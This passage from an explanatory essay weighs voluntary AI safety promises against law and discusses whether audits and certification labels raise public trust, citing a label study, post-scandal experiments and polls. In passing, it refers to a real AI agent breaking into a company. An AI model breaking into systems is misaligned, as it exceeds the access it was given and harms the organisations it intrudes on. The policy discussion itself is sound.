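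That finding supports both sides. Voluntary promises can do real good, but companies keep them because they fear something worse, so a promise that removes the fear also removes the reason to keep it. Companies' behaviour in 2026 is consistent with this, though both of these examples could be coincidences. OpenAI slowed down within weeks of a scandal and days of a senator's threat, and the accord gained its deadlines after voters had given control of Congress to a party that wants mandatory testing.

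The two sides agree more than they seem to about the order of practice and law, and the European code and SB 53 show that practice can come first. But the defenders' argument works only if a law eventually follows, and a promise with no expiry date can delay that law indefinitely. A government could put the accord's steps into a bill now and have it take effect in a year, after the first audits have shown what is practical.

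### Whether promises and audits raise trust

There is little direct evidence on whether safety commitments make the public trust AI developers more. The California report's claim that transparency can advance public trust is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than an experiment with the public.

The closest experiments concern products. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the United States census, about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. A label raised people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could settle worries about privacy better than worries about how well the system worked.

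These people were judging hypothetical products, and none of them had just read about a real AI agent breaking into a company. A label also raises trust whether or not the audit behind it was any good, so it helps a company with a lenient auditor almost as much as one with a strict auditor. The Japanese experiments on companies after a scandal are a better guide to the accord. In those experiments, people trusted a company more when it volunteered for both monitoring and penalties. The accord offers monitoring without penalties, and nobody has tested whether monitoring alone is enough.

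American polls show wide support for independent testing and little faith in rules that the companies propose. This suggests that people would welcome real outside audits and give little weight to promises that only the companies enforce. A pollster could test this by describing the accord to one random group, the accord with penalties and assigned auditors to a second, and neither to a third, then asking all three how far they trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly.
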